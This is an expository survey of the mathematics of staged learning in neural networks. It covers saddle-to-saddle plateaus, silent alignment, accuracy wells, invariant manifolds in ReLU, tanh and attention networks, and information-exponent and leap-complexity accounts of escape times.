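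Plateaus disappear in the lazy regime because the weights barely change. The gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the other layers, so a given error keeps producing nearly the same correction throughout training. The network then learns like a single matrix. If the loss function is strictly convex in the overall map, the loss falls exponentially from the first step, and adding layers only changes the effective learning rate. In the feature-learning regime, of which saddle-to-saddle training is the extreme case, the weights have to change substantially, so the speed of learning changes with them.

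Lazy training is fast, but the solutions it finds can be worse. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on 20% of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix with a single mode and tested them on the rest. The lazy networks found solutions with almost the maximum of 30 modes, and they predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero for each one. The error of the saddle-to-saddle networks approached zero, because they learn one mode at a time and so reach a one-mode solution before more complex ones, and this matrix had only one mode.

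Width alone doesn't decide whether a network is lazy. Wendin and Altafini point to work showing that suitable starting weights can make a narrow network lazy or keep an infinitely wide one from being lazy. The relative size of the layers' weights also matters, since the imbalance that Dominé and colleagues studied can make even a network with small weights lazy.

### How much of the staircase is proved?

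The depth law above assumes an aligned start with equal layers. Jacot and colleagues prove that the first escape goes as expected without either assumption. They fix the width, draw the initial weights independently at random, and take the limit as the size of those weights goes to zero. They assume that one mode is strictly stronger than the rest, but allow any twice-differentiable convex loss that the zero map doesn't already minimize.

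In this limit, training leaves the saddle point at zero along a path on which the network has an effective width of one, meaning that it behaves as if every hidden layer had one unit. The path leads to a saddle point of the full network at which the overall map still has only one mode. The escape time follows the same logarithm or power of the initialisation scale as in the table.

For two or three matrices, this happens with probability 1. For four or more, Jacot and colleagues proved only that the probability is at least one half, because they couldn't rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle point connected to it. They expect the true probability to be 1 here too.

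They conjecture that this process repeats, with the effective width growing at each saddle point until training reaches a minimum. Their proof doesn't extend to the later escapes for two reasons. Random starting weights make training unlikely to leave zero in an unfavorable direction, but nothing guarantees that it approaches the next saddle point in a favorable one. In deeper networks, the loss also has a more complicated shape around the later saddle points than around zero.

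Simulations support the conjecture. A network with four matrices and 100 units per hidden layer, trained to complete a 10 × 10 matrix with three modes, went through three plateaus. It closely followed the path of a greedy algorithm that trains a network of width one until it stops improving, adds a unit to each hidden layer, and repeats.

Researchers have proved the full staircase in some two-layer cases. In one of the latest proofs, *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) assume whitened inputs and a start in which W₂ is zero and W₁ has random orthogonal rows of length √(2ρ). For small ρ, the network learns a mode of strength s at about t = ln(1/ρ)/(2s). This agrees with the two-layer escape law, since ρ corresponds to ε². Between the times when successive modes are learned, the overall map is close to the target map with the weaker modes missing.

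### Turning before growing

Martin and colleagues calculate how silent alignment, described earlier, works in very large two-layer networks, where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow in proportion and the number of modes grows with them. They combine an exact solution of the two-layer equations with random matrix theory, and their results closely match simulations with 500 inputs. As ρ shrinks, the directions of the network's overall map line up with the modes in a time that doesn't depend on ρ, but the loss starts to fall only at times proportional to ln(1/ρ).

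The early turning also puts the modes in order. The k strongest modes separate from the rest at a rate that depends on g, the gap in strength between mode k and the next. The remaining misalignment shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2gt). If there are so many modes that their strengths form a continuous range, the gap vanishes and the misalignment is only guaranteed to shrink like 1/t.

At time t, the network has learned all the modes stronger than ln(1/ρ)/(2t), up to the number that its hidden layer can represent. As this threshold falls, it passes the modes one by one, so the loss drops in visible steps if there are few modes. If there are very many, the steps merge into a smooth decline, even though each mode is still either almost absent or almost fully learned.

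Silent alignment is less clearly separated from learning in deeper networks. In a two-layer network near zero, weights change at a rate proportional to their own size, so tiny weights turn as quickly as larger ones. With D matrices, the relative rate of change is about s·w^(D−2). When D is three or more, this rate is tiny at the start, so the weights turn slowly too. Atanasov and colleagues found that in this case, the alignment time and the learning time grow with the same exponent as the starting weights shrink, so smaller weights no longer make alignment earlier relative to learning. In their simulations with three matrices, alignment still came first.

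They also saw alignment before the main growth in a deep nonlinear image network, trained with Adam on 100 whitened photographs. The separation between alignment and growth is weaker with unwhitened inputs, and they explain why in the linear case. The early gradient turns the weights towards the input-output correlations. With whitened inputs, these correlations point in the same directions as the target map. With unwhitened inputs they generally don't, so the weights have to turn again later. This fits with Martin and colleagues' equations for early training, which suggest that the initial turn doesn't depend on whitening.

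### Accuracy that rises and falls while the loss is flat

A classifier chooses the class with the largest output, however small that output is. A network whose outputs are all a millionth of their correct size can therefore classify perfectly while its loss has barely changed since the start of training.

Gusev and colleagues found that such a network can also lose this ability before the loss changes. Accuracy rises early, falls, and recovers much later, a pattern they call an accuracy well. Accuracy tends to be lowest around the time the loss starts to fall noticeably.

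In a two-layer linear network, the pattern arises because the modes grow at different rates. When training starts from small random weights, a mode with final strength s has an average strength at time t proportional to sinh(2st), where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. For small x, sinh(x) is close to x, so at first the modes have nearly the right proportions and the network classifies as the fully trained one would. Later, sinh(x) grows exponentially, and the stronger modes become too large relative to the weaker ones. For modes with final strengths 2 and 1, the ratio is 2.04 at t = 0.1, close to the correct value of 2, but about 55 at t = 2. The network then classifies almost entirely by its strongest mode. It recovers when that mode stops growing and the others catch up.

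Their most extreme example is a task in which each of p inputs is randomly assigned one of p outputs as its correct answer. The strength of an output's mode is the square root of the number of inputs with that answer, so modes for more common answers grow faster. For inputs with less common answers, the correct signal eventually becomes so weak by comparison that amplified random variation from the starting weights determines the prediction. Gusev and colleagues prove that, as the starting weights shrink to zero and the task then grows, accuracy during training rises to 100%, falls to 0%, and later returns to 100% for good. Accuracy recovers only if the hidden layer has more than about 0.63p units, because that is how many different outputs occur as answers.

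If each output is the answer for exactly one input, all the modes are equally strong and a two-layer network has no well. A single matrix can't have a well either if the finished map classifies every example correctly. For three or more matrices, the proof covers the rise and the change to classifying by the strongest mode alone. It relies on the first-escape theorem and holds with the same probabilities. Recovery from a random start is unproved at these depths because existing results don't rule out that training ends at a saddle point.

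Gusev and colleagues also found accuracy wells outside linear networks, in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and in convolutional networks trained on photographs. In the photograph experiments, accuracy on the training images and on new images rose and fell together. On the digits, the drop in accuracy was smaller with Adam than with ordinary gradient descent. With larger starting weights, accuracy usually rose more steadily. Accuracy never fully recovered in some narrow linear networks on the random-answer task, which ended with much lower loss but worse accuracy than they had early in training.

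## Which nonlinear networks also learn in stages?

Several kinds of nonlinear network, including ReLU networks and simplified attention layers, also go through plateaus and sharp drops in loss when their weights start very small. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, trace this pattern to a structure shared by all networks whose layers add up the outputs of interchangeable units. These units can be neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels, which are small filters applied at every position of an image. At each plateau, the network computes a function that a narrower network of the same design could compute, and each drop adds one or a few units to its effective width.

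Saad and Solla analyzed plateaus in two-layer nonlinear networks in 1995. In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari found that the critical points of such networks (the weight settings where the gradient is zero) form a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues extend this hierarchy to kernels and attention heads, and add an account of how training moves from one level to the next.

### A narrow network inside a wide one

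In their notation, unit i has input weights uᵢ and output weights vᵢ, and the layer computes the sum of φ(x; uᵢ)vᵢ over all its units. Here φ(x; uᵢ) is unit i's response to the input x, which for a ReLU neuron is ReLU(uᵢ·x).

Suppose a narrow network is at a critical point. We can add a neuron by copying the input weights of an existing one and splitting its output weight v between the two, with γv for the copy and (1 − γ)v for the original. Both neurons respond identically, so the network's outputs and errors stay the same. The gradient for an output weight depends only on the neuron's response and the errors, so it is still zero. The gradient for each neuron's input weights is the old gradient multiplied by γ or 1 − γ, so it is also zero. The wider network therefore has a critical point with the same loss for every value of γ.

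Some activation functions allow other ways to add a unit. If a unit with zero weights gives no response, the extra unit can have zero weights. A copied ReLU unit can have rescaled input weights, because doubling them doubles the response. In a linear layer, the extra unit can be any combination of the others if their output weights compensate. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, training passed near saddle points of these three kinds but not near those made by plain copying.

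How a neuron is added to a network can determine whether the result is a saddle point or a local minimum. Suppose a ReLU network without bias terms has to output 1 for the inputs 1 and −1. One neuron can respond to only one of them, so the best it can do is output 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Adding a neuron with zero weights gives a saddle point, because changing its input weight to −0.1 and its output weight to 0.1 raises the second output to 0.01 and lowers the loss. But if the added neuron is a copy of the first, neither responds to −1, and no small change to the weights will make them respond. The network is then at a local minimum, although two neurons could fit the data perfectly. Deep linear networks have no such local minima. In other networks, embedded critical points with excess loss are saddle points only under certain conditions, which Zhang and colleagues describe as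 mild.

### Paths that keep a wide network narrow

Two neurons with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal and act as one neuron with twice the output weight. The weight settings where two neurons are equal form an invariant manifold. Zhang and colleagues prove that similar manifolds exist for the other constructions. A unit with zero weights and zero response stays at zero, ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional, and units in a linear layer that are combinations of one another stay that way. Each constraint reduces the effective width by one.

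The manifolds also provide routes between critical points. At a saddle point with effective width h, a small, carefully chosen change to the weights breaks one constraint. The network then stays on a manifold with effective width h + 1 until it settles at a critical point there, usually another saddle point. The theorems on critical points and manifolds hold for deep networks, any training data and any twice-differentiable loss. They don't show that training from random weights will follow such a route.

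It is also unclear whether the list of manifolds is complete. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) proves that, in generic two-layer networks with one output, every manifold that is invariant for all datasets and losses comes from a symmetry of the network, such as the freedom to swap two neurons. The proof requires a smooth activation function that isn't a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, linear and quadratic units. Particular datasets might still create additional manifolds. If the corresponding list of critical points were complete, a plateau would be a reliable sign that the network was computing something a narrower one could compute.

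### Two reasons why one part grows first

Training can follow one of these routes only if the weights in part of the network grow large while the rest are still near zero. Zhang and colleagues call this timescale separation. They find two causes of it in two-layer networks, and which one applies depends on how a unit's response varies with its input weights.

If the response is linear in the weights, stronger modes grow faster in every unit, as in the two-layer solution, so the data separate the modes. Once the strongest mode has grown, all the units are active, but their weights point in the same direction, so the effective width is one. Zhang and colleagues prove this for small random weights. If several modes tie for strongest, they grow together, and the effective width rises at once by the number of tied modes.

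If the response is quadratic in the weights, the starting sizes separate the units. One example is a neuron that responds with (u·x)². Another is a head in linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax function that normally turns a head's scores into proportions. The head's response contains the product of two sets of weights, called keys and queries. In both examples, growth near zero speeds up as the weights get larger. The simplest equation with this property is

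dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

The table follows two units that start at 0.01 and 0.008.

| Time | Larger unit | Smaller unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 90 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 99 | 1.000 | 0.038 |

The larger unit started 25% ahead and is now 26 times the size of the smaller one. Under dv/dt = v, it would still be 25% ahead, and the smaller unit would have reached 0.8. Starting both units at a hundredth of these sizes would raise the final ratio to about 2,500. In a real network, the leading unit stops growing once it has reduced the error as far as it can. The remaining units are still near zero, and the same process repeats among them.

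Zhang and colleagues derive the same result for the full early equations of a quadratic layer, using an order-of-magnitude argument. Their account of the later stages is heuristic in both cases. It assumes that the equations near the next saddle point have a similar form to those near zero, and nobody has worked out how close to a manifold the weights must be for the argument to hold. For responses that are cubic or of higher degree, they conjecture that the largest unit gains an even greater lead, and a simulation of a cubic network supports this. For other smooth activation functions, the first nonzero term of the power series around zero predicts the first stage but not always the later ones. For example, a tanh network initially learns like a linear network but may later learn differently.

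The causes of staged learning also produce different weights. In a linear layer, each mode ends up spread over all the units, while a quadratic layer stores each new piece in one unit. This should make it easier to identify what each unit in a quadratic layer does and to remove units that do little.

### What shortens a plateau, and in which networks

If Zhang and colleagues are right about the two causes, the same change should affect the two classes of network differently. They tested this on a fully connected linear network and on linear self-attention. In each, three singular values followed a power law, proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ), so a smaller κ brings them closer together.

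| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | almost no effect | shorter plateaus |
| Smaller κ | shorter plateaus | shorter plateaus |
| κ = 0, so all strengths are equal | only the initial plateau remains | shorter plateaus, but still several |

The last row is the best evidence for the distinction. When the strengths are equal, a linear network learns all the modes at once, in a single drop in the loss. The attention heads still start at different sizes, so they still grow one after another. The effect of width also supports the distinction. With more heads, the largest random starting values are closer together, so the next head follows sooner. Adding units to a linear network doesn't change the singular values, so the timing stays about the same once there are enough units to represent every mode.

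Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus, as expected, but at intermediate scales the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

Networks can also learn in stages from large initial weights. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large low-rank weights, which represented only a few modes, plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially at first, then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops. The plateaus arise because the network starts near an invariant manifold with too few effective units for the task. When the large weights already had the required effective width, the loss fell quickly without a plateau, but the network still reached a low-rank solution typical of feature learning. An exponential loss curve is therefore not enough to show that training is lazy.

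The pattern also appeared when two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units learned to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, starting from weights of about 0.000001. Both kinds of network went through a second plateau, which was longer for pairs that are harder to tell apart. The singular value that governs this plateau in the linear network is 3.90 for zeros and ones but 1.38 for threes and fives. Each drop in loss coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first weight matrix, and the third singular value stayed near zero.

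Zhang and colleagues studied the training dynamics of deeper networks only in simulation. Their most relevant test for language models varied the skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in transformers. They trained four-layer linear and ReLU networks with no skip connection, one around a single layer, or one around two layers. All learned in stages, but skipping more layers made learning faster. The weights in skipped layers can stay near zero while the others grow, so the network behaves like a shallower one. Since the escape time rises steeply with depth, a deep network with skip connections may have much shorter plateaus than its number of layers suggests.

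### Predicting which neuron comes next

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for predicting the order, timing and size of the drops in loss in two-layer networks with small starting weights. The procedure divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero. During a plateau, the active neurons barely change, while each dormant neuron's weights change direction so that its output correlates better with the remaining error, which is the target minus the network's current output. This correlation, called the neuron's utility, determines how fast the neuron grows.

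The procedure adds up each dormant neuron's utility over time. The first neuron whose total reaches a threshold, which depends on its starting size, becomes active. All the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the next round begins.

Kunin and colleagues prove that the procedure matches gradient flow, in the limit of small starting weights, for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own pair of weights and the inputs never mix. For ordinary linear networks, they had to replace neurons with directions in the hidden layer, which fits the distinction Zhang and colleagues draw between directions and units. They conjecture a resulting sequence of losses and jump times that covers inputs that are not whitened, and it matched their simulations well.

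Their main nonlinear example is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by p. The network squares the input to each hidden neuron. It receives each number as a shifted copy of a fixed list of p values, which is a sum of waves with different frequencies. The analysis predicts that the network learns the waves from strongest to weakest. Learning a wave of strength A lowers the loss by A²/p. The estimated minimum wait contains a factor of 1/A³, so halving the strength multiplies that factor by eight. In a simulation with p = 20 and waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned them in that order. The formula predicts that the loss falls by 5, 1.25 and 0.31 respectively.

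The derivation assumes that a whole group of neurons with the same frequency activates at once, whereas the general procedure activates one neuron at a time. The rule also depends on the waves having different strengths. In the more common one-hot encoding, the list contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which makes all the waves equally strong. The order then can't come from the data, and which frequency is learned first would have to depend on differences between the starting weights.

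### The whole staircase in a ReLU network

A ReLU neuron's response is linear in its weights only while the neuron is active, so ReLU falls outside both cases that Zhang and colleagues analyze. They conjecture that it behaves like the linear case. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, have since proved that the full sequence of plateaus occurs in two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs have length one and are at right angles to each other.

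At the start, each neuron responds to a random subset of the training examples and can help fit those whose targets have the same sign as its output weight. While the neuron is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of √(Σy²)/n, where n is the total number of examples and the sum runs over the targets y that it can still help fit. The first neuron to become large fits all its examples in a single drop in the loss. The other neurons keep the size they have reached, but examples already fitted no longer contribute to their growth.

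For example, take six training examples with a target of 1. Neuron A responds to the first four and neuron B to the last three, so both respond to the fourth. Their growth rates are √4/6 = 0.333 and √3/6 = 0.289. From a starting size of 0.000001, A becomes large at about t = 41, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.167. This leaves B with only two examples to fit, so its rate drops to 0.236 and it becomes large at about t = 49 instead of t = 48.

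Every neuron starts at the same size here, so the order of learning arises differently than in a quadratic layer. The random starting directions determine which examples each neuron responds to, and the targets determine how fast it then grows.

The theorem applies in the limit of vanishing starting weights and holds with high probability once the number of neurons is a modest multiple of log n. An earlier proof for this kind of data needed a number of neurons exponential in n. A network that wide probably contains one neuron that responds to all the positive targets and another that responds to all the negative ones, so its loss drops only twice. When Town and colleagues trained six neurons on 64 examples, the loss dropped at the predicted times. Requiring inputs at right angles is a severe restriction because real examples overlap, and fitting one changes the errors on others.

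*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) analyzes gradient descent with finite steps for a ReLU network learning a linear function. Starting from small random values, the hidden weights first align with the target direction and then grow, as in silent alignment. Because there is only one direction to learn, this result supports the account of a single escape but not that of a staircase.

### Deeper ReLU networks

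*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how a ReLU network of any depth leaves the saddle point at zero. Multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᴸ, where L is the number of matrices, just as in a deep linear network. Therefore, once the weights have settled into an escape direction, which they keep while they grow, the remaining escape time depends on their size through the same logarithm or power as in a linear network, with an escape speed in place of the mode strength.

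Their main theorem describes the fastest escape direction. In this direction, for large enough ℓ, the ratio of the second singular value to the first in layer ℓ's weight matrix is at most a constant times ℓ^(−1/4). The later layers' weight matrices are therefore close to rank one, and their ReLUs leave most values unchanged, so that part of the network is nearly linear. The bound tightens slowly with depth, halving each time ℓ grows by a factor of 16.

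In the fastest escape direction, the early layers can have rank above one. Bantzis and colleagues give an example in which a network with three matrices is trained on eight points on a circle, with targets that alternate in sign. If every matrix has rank one, the highest possible escape speed is about 0.414, but a first matrix of rank two allows a speed of 0.5. In their simulations, gradient descent was more likely to find the faster direction in wider networks, but it remains a conjecture that it finds the fastest direction in wide networks generally.

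They also trained a six-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits and saw two plateaus. After the first, each matrix had one dominant singular value, most clearly in the later layers, and a second emerged towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four. Smaller starting weights are enough to make the plateaus clearer in a deep linear network, but a ReLU network may also need more layers.

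*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* extends the theory beyond the first escape to later saddle points of deep networks, where some neurons have zero weights. It covers activation functions such as ReLU and its powers. If training starts close enough to one of these points, it provably stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights stay small and settle into a direction, much as they do near zero. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent then approached another saddle point of the same kind, and neurons whose weights had shrunk to zero before the escape stayed at zero. Based on this pattern, the paper trains networks by starting with one neuron per layer, then repeatedly adding neurons and retraining. It does not prove that ordinary training reaches the next saddle point.

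## Where do nonlinear activations break the linear account?

Most smooth activation functions are close to a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights starts out behaving much like a deep linear network. The linear account can fail later, when the weights have grown enough for the curvature to matter. It can also fail from the first step if the target has no linear part.

### Why a tanh network can lose the staircase

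In a two-layer tanh network with small random weights, the neurons' input weights turn towards the strongest mode as they grow, so the weight matrix becomes nearly rank one. In a linear or ReLU network, this would put the weights close to an invariant manifold that leads to the next saddle point. Zhang and colleagues point out that rank-one weights generally don't form such a manifold in a tanh network.

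In a linear network, neurons with parallel input weights can stay parallel during training because doubling a neuron's input weights doubles its response. This is only approximately true of tanh neurons, and only when their inputs are small. Suppose one tanh neuron has input weights twice as large as another's. When the smaller neuron's total input is 0.1, the two responses are 0.100 and 0.197, which is close to double. When it is 1, they are 0.76 and 0.96, because the larger neuron is near its maximum, where changing its input weights has little effect. Different training examples therefore dominate the two neurons' gradients, and their weights stop being parallel.

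Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks "probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general". They contrast tanh with the activation function z·tanh(z), which is close to z² near zero. With this function, one neuron outgrows the rest, as in a quadratic network. This keeps training close to an invariant manifold, and their simulated network learned in stages. A curved activation function can therefore still produce saddle-to-saddle dynamics, but only if the early growth leads to a manifold that exists for that function.

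Tanh networks can still have plateaus. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, study one with two hidden neurons and trace its plateaus to weight settings where a network with one hidden neuron, or none, could compute the same function. They conjecture that training passes several such saddle regions before it settles. The tanh networks that Saxe and colleagues trained in 2013 also followed the linear curves fairly well, so how much of the linear pattern of plateaus and jumps remains seems to depend on the task.

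### Layers that no longer grow in balance

The two-layer solution relied on a² − b² staying constant. In a deeper linear network, the difference between the sums of squared weights in any two adjacent layers also stays constant. This is why a single weight w could stand for every layer in the depth law.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how fast this difference changes for any smooth activation function f. The rate depends on what they call the homogeneity defect,

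z·f′(z) − f(z),

where z is a neuron's total input. Enlarging the later layer's weights by 1% changes the signal that a neuron passes on by 1% of f(z). Enlarging the earlier layer's weights by 1% changes z by 1%, and so changes the signal by about 1% of z·f′(z). If the two effects are equal, the squared sizes of the two layers grow at the same rate.

The defect is zφ′(z) − φ(z), where φ is the activation function. For ReLU, this is z − z = 0 when z is positive and 0 − 0 = 0 when z is negative, so the balance is exact. For tanh, the defect is about −2z³/3 when z is small. It is −0.0007 at z = 0.1 and grows to −0.34 at z = 1.

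A single tanh neuron with input weight a and output weight b shows the effect when its input and target are both fixed at 1. Gradient flow conserves b² − sinh²(a), whereas in the linear version it conserves b² − a². From tiny equal weights, training ends at about a = 1.06 and b = 1.27, while the linear version ends with both at 1. The output weight grows more because tanh flattens out, so further increases in a change the output less.

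During the first plateau, z is so small that the defect hardly matters. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the layers stay close enough to balance for a version of the linear depth law to hold. Their theorem covers deep networks with one output that train by gradient flow on squared error. The activation function must be smooth, with f(0) = 0 and a positive slope there, which admits tanh and two smooth relatives of ReLU called GELU and SiLU. If the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size, the escape time is proportional to

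- 1/Γ when r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ when r = 2,
- 1/(Γ·ε^(r−2)) when r is 3 or more.

Γ replaces the mode strength. It is the length of the vector obtained by averaging the product of each input and its target over the data.

The total number of layers affects only the constant of proportionality. In a network with ten layers, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the escape time if two layers start small. It multiplies the escape time by 10 if three do, and by 100 million if all ten do. A layer that starts small has to grow to many times its initial size before the network can leave the saddle point. The other layers already pass the signal on at close to full strength and barely change during the escape.

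Rawal and DeWeese tested the law for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted the constant at the smallest ε and then closely predicted the escape times at the other values of ε. Constants fitted to training on handwritten digits also predicted the escape times for training on photographs. In a comparison of tanh, GELU and SiLU with r = 4, the fitted constant drifted by only about 3% until ε reached 40% of the escape threshold. These tests are good evidence for how the escape time depends on ε and Γ, but they provide little evidence about its absolute length, which the theory can't predict without a fitted constant.

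The theorem excludes ReLU because ReLU has a kink at zero, and it covers training only up to the first escape. By then, the layers that started small have grown mainly along one direction, and their weights in other directions may still be tiny, so the same argument does not automatically apply again.

### Several features in a single step

Rawal and DeWeese show that during the first escape of a network with only one output, the features of a complicated target do not each act as a mode that the network learns in turn. Their target is a sum of nonlinear features. Each feature applies the activation function to the input's component along its own direction and multiplies the result by a strength β.

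Near the saddle point the network is almost linear, so it can respond only to the linear part of each feature. These parts add up to a single vector, so the weights grow along one direction and the network's correlations with all the features rise together in fixed proportions. For example, with whitened inputs and two features at right angles with strengths 3 and 1, the correlations stay close to a 3 to 1 ratio once the weights have grown well beyond their starting size.

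A deep linear network with one output would behave the same way, because its input-output correlation matrix has a single row and therefore a single mode. The mistake is in counting nonlinear features as modes, not in the linear theory.

Features can also cancel each other. For whitened inputs, two equally strong features whose directions are 170 degrees apart give about an eighth of the Γ that two at right angles give, so the predicted wait is about eight times longer. Rawal and DeWeese confirmed the slowdown by rotating two features towards cancellation. An estimate based on each feature's strength alone would not have predicted the slowdown.

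The joint escape requires that the network have one output and that the linear parts of the features not cancel completely. Among inputs with the same value along a feature's direction, the average input must also be proportional to that value, as it is for Gaussian (bell-curve) data. The result covers only the linear parts of the features. The network still has to learn their curved parts after the escape, perhaps in separate stages. With several outputs there can be several modes again, and Rawal and DeWeese leave that case open.

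### Targets with no linear part

If Γ is zero, the escape law gives an infinite wait. The simplest example is the parity of two signs. Each input is 1 or −1, the four combinations are equally common, and the target is the product of the two inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | Target | x₁ × target | x₂ × target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

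The last two columns add up to zero, so neither input correlates with the target. There are no modes, and the best linear map outputs zero for every input. A deep linear network would learn nothing useful, however long it trained. Four ReLU neurons are enough to compute the target exactly, as

½[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)],

and ReLU networks do learn it from small weights.

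The three-bit parities that Baherwani and colleagues gave their transformer have no linear part either, so there are no singular values to set the waiting time. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) show what sets it for targets that depend on one unknown direction in the space of N Gaussian inputs. The target applies a known function to the input's component along that direction. The model applies the same function to the component along its own direction, which training adjusts after every example, using each example once.

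Let m be the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is about 1/√N at a random start and reaches 1 when learning is perfect. The average loss depends only on m. Ben Arous and colleagues define the information exponent k as the lowest power of m in the formula for this loss, ignoring the constant term. The exponent k is 1 whenever the target has some linear correlation with the inputs.

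While m is small, it grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1), as the weight w does in a deep linear network with k matrices. Raising the target's information exponent therefore lengthens the plateau in the same way as adding depth, even though this model has one layer and its weights are not small.

When k is 3 or more, this growth equation alone predicts a wait of about N^(k/2) steps. But the gradient from a single example is noisy, so training needs smaller steps, which raises the number of examples required to about N^(k−1). The table shows the theoretical scaling for N = 3,000, omitting constants and, for k = 3, logarithmic factors.

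| Target function | Information exponent | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 3,000 |
| z² | 2 | 24,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 9,000,000 |

The average of z·z³ is 3 for a standard Gaussian z, so subtracting 3z from the target z³ removes its linear correlation with z exactly. This small change makes learning thousands of times slower. When k is 2 or more, the model uses almost all the examples while m is still close to zero. For any k, the final descent needs only a number of examples proportional to N.

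Ben Arous and colleagues also consider a linear model trained to fit z² − 1. Its average loss is the same in every direction, so its weights wander without making progress.

### How one product makes the next one easier

The information exponent describes a single escape. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) propose a measure for the whole staircase, called leap complexity. In its simplest form, it applies to a target that depends on a few of d inputs, each a random sign. Any such target is a sum of products of those inputs. The leap complexity is the largest number of new inputs that any one product adds when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible.

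For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1 because each product adds one new input, while z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone has leap 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps, or about d steps if L is 1, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, the first target would take about a hundred steps and the second about a million, although both involve the same four inputs.

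The single product is slow to learn because the network has to find all four inputs at once. At a random start, the gradient for the relevant weights is only of order d^(−3/2), or 0.001 for d = 100. In the longer target, z₁ gives a strong gradient from the beginning. Once some neurons respond to z₁, the product z₁z₂ gives them a usable gradient for z₂. Each later product does the same for the next input.

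In one experiment, a two-layer network with 300 neurons took d = 100 inputs and learned a sum of four products, which multiplied together the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The loss fell in four stages, after waits of roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. A linear network would have learned only the first term, removing a quarter of the initial squared error. All four products had the same coefficient, so differences in strength can't explain the order in which the network learned them.

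Much of this remains a conjecture, and the conjecture allows exceptions for special choices of coefficients. The proof covers two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, for targets in which each product contains the previous one. It also requires training the layers one after the other, with an extra operation that keeps the weights from growing too large. Both the conjecture and the proof assume independent inputs and a fresh example at every step, so neither applies directly to correlated inputs.

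### Pathways that switch on and off

A ReLU neuron acts as a linear neuron with a switch. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) turn this into a solvable model, the gated deep linear network. They add switches, called gates, to the units and connections of a linear network and specify in advance which gates are open for each training example. Each route from input to output, which they call a pathway, is then its own deep linear network.

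The gates enter the training equations only through the correlation matrices. Each pathway's input-output correlation matrix includes only the examples that open that pathway. If the matrices share the same input and output directions, and the weights start aligned with those directions, a few numbers per mode are again enough to describe training.

A network with gated pathways can learn the parity of two signs if each of the four examples has its own pathway. The example (1, 1) contributes the correlations (¼, ¼), so its pathway has a mode of strength 0.35, as do the other three. The four correlation vectors sum to zero, so a network without gates learns nothing. With separate pathways, all four modes grow at the same time and the loss drops once. This solution closely matched ten simulations of a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons.

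The model of Saxe and colleagues is hard to apply to ReLU networks because the gates in a ReLU network depend on the weights, and the model has no mechanism for choosing gates. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *Make Haste Slowly* that one can always copy the gates from a trained ReLU network, but the resulting model explains something only if it has few pathways.

They compared two plausible sets of gates on a modified parity task, with a third input that was Δ when the target was 1 and −Δ when it was −1. One set had a pathway for each class, which exploits the third input. The other had a pathway for each example. Their mode strengths follow from the data:

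- Δ/2 for a pathway per class,
- √(2 + Δ²)/4 for a pathway per example.

The two are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Jarvis and colleagues found that ReLU networks matched the faster gated network on either side of this value. Below it, the networks used the more complicated solution because it was quicker to learn, even though a linear one works for any Δ above zero. Mode strength still predicts the outcome, but only after someone has listed the possible gates.

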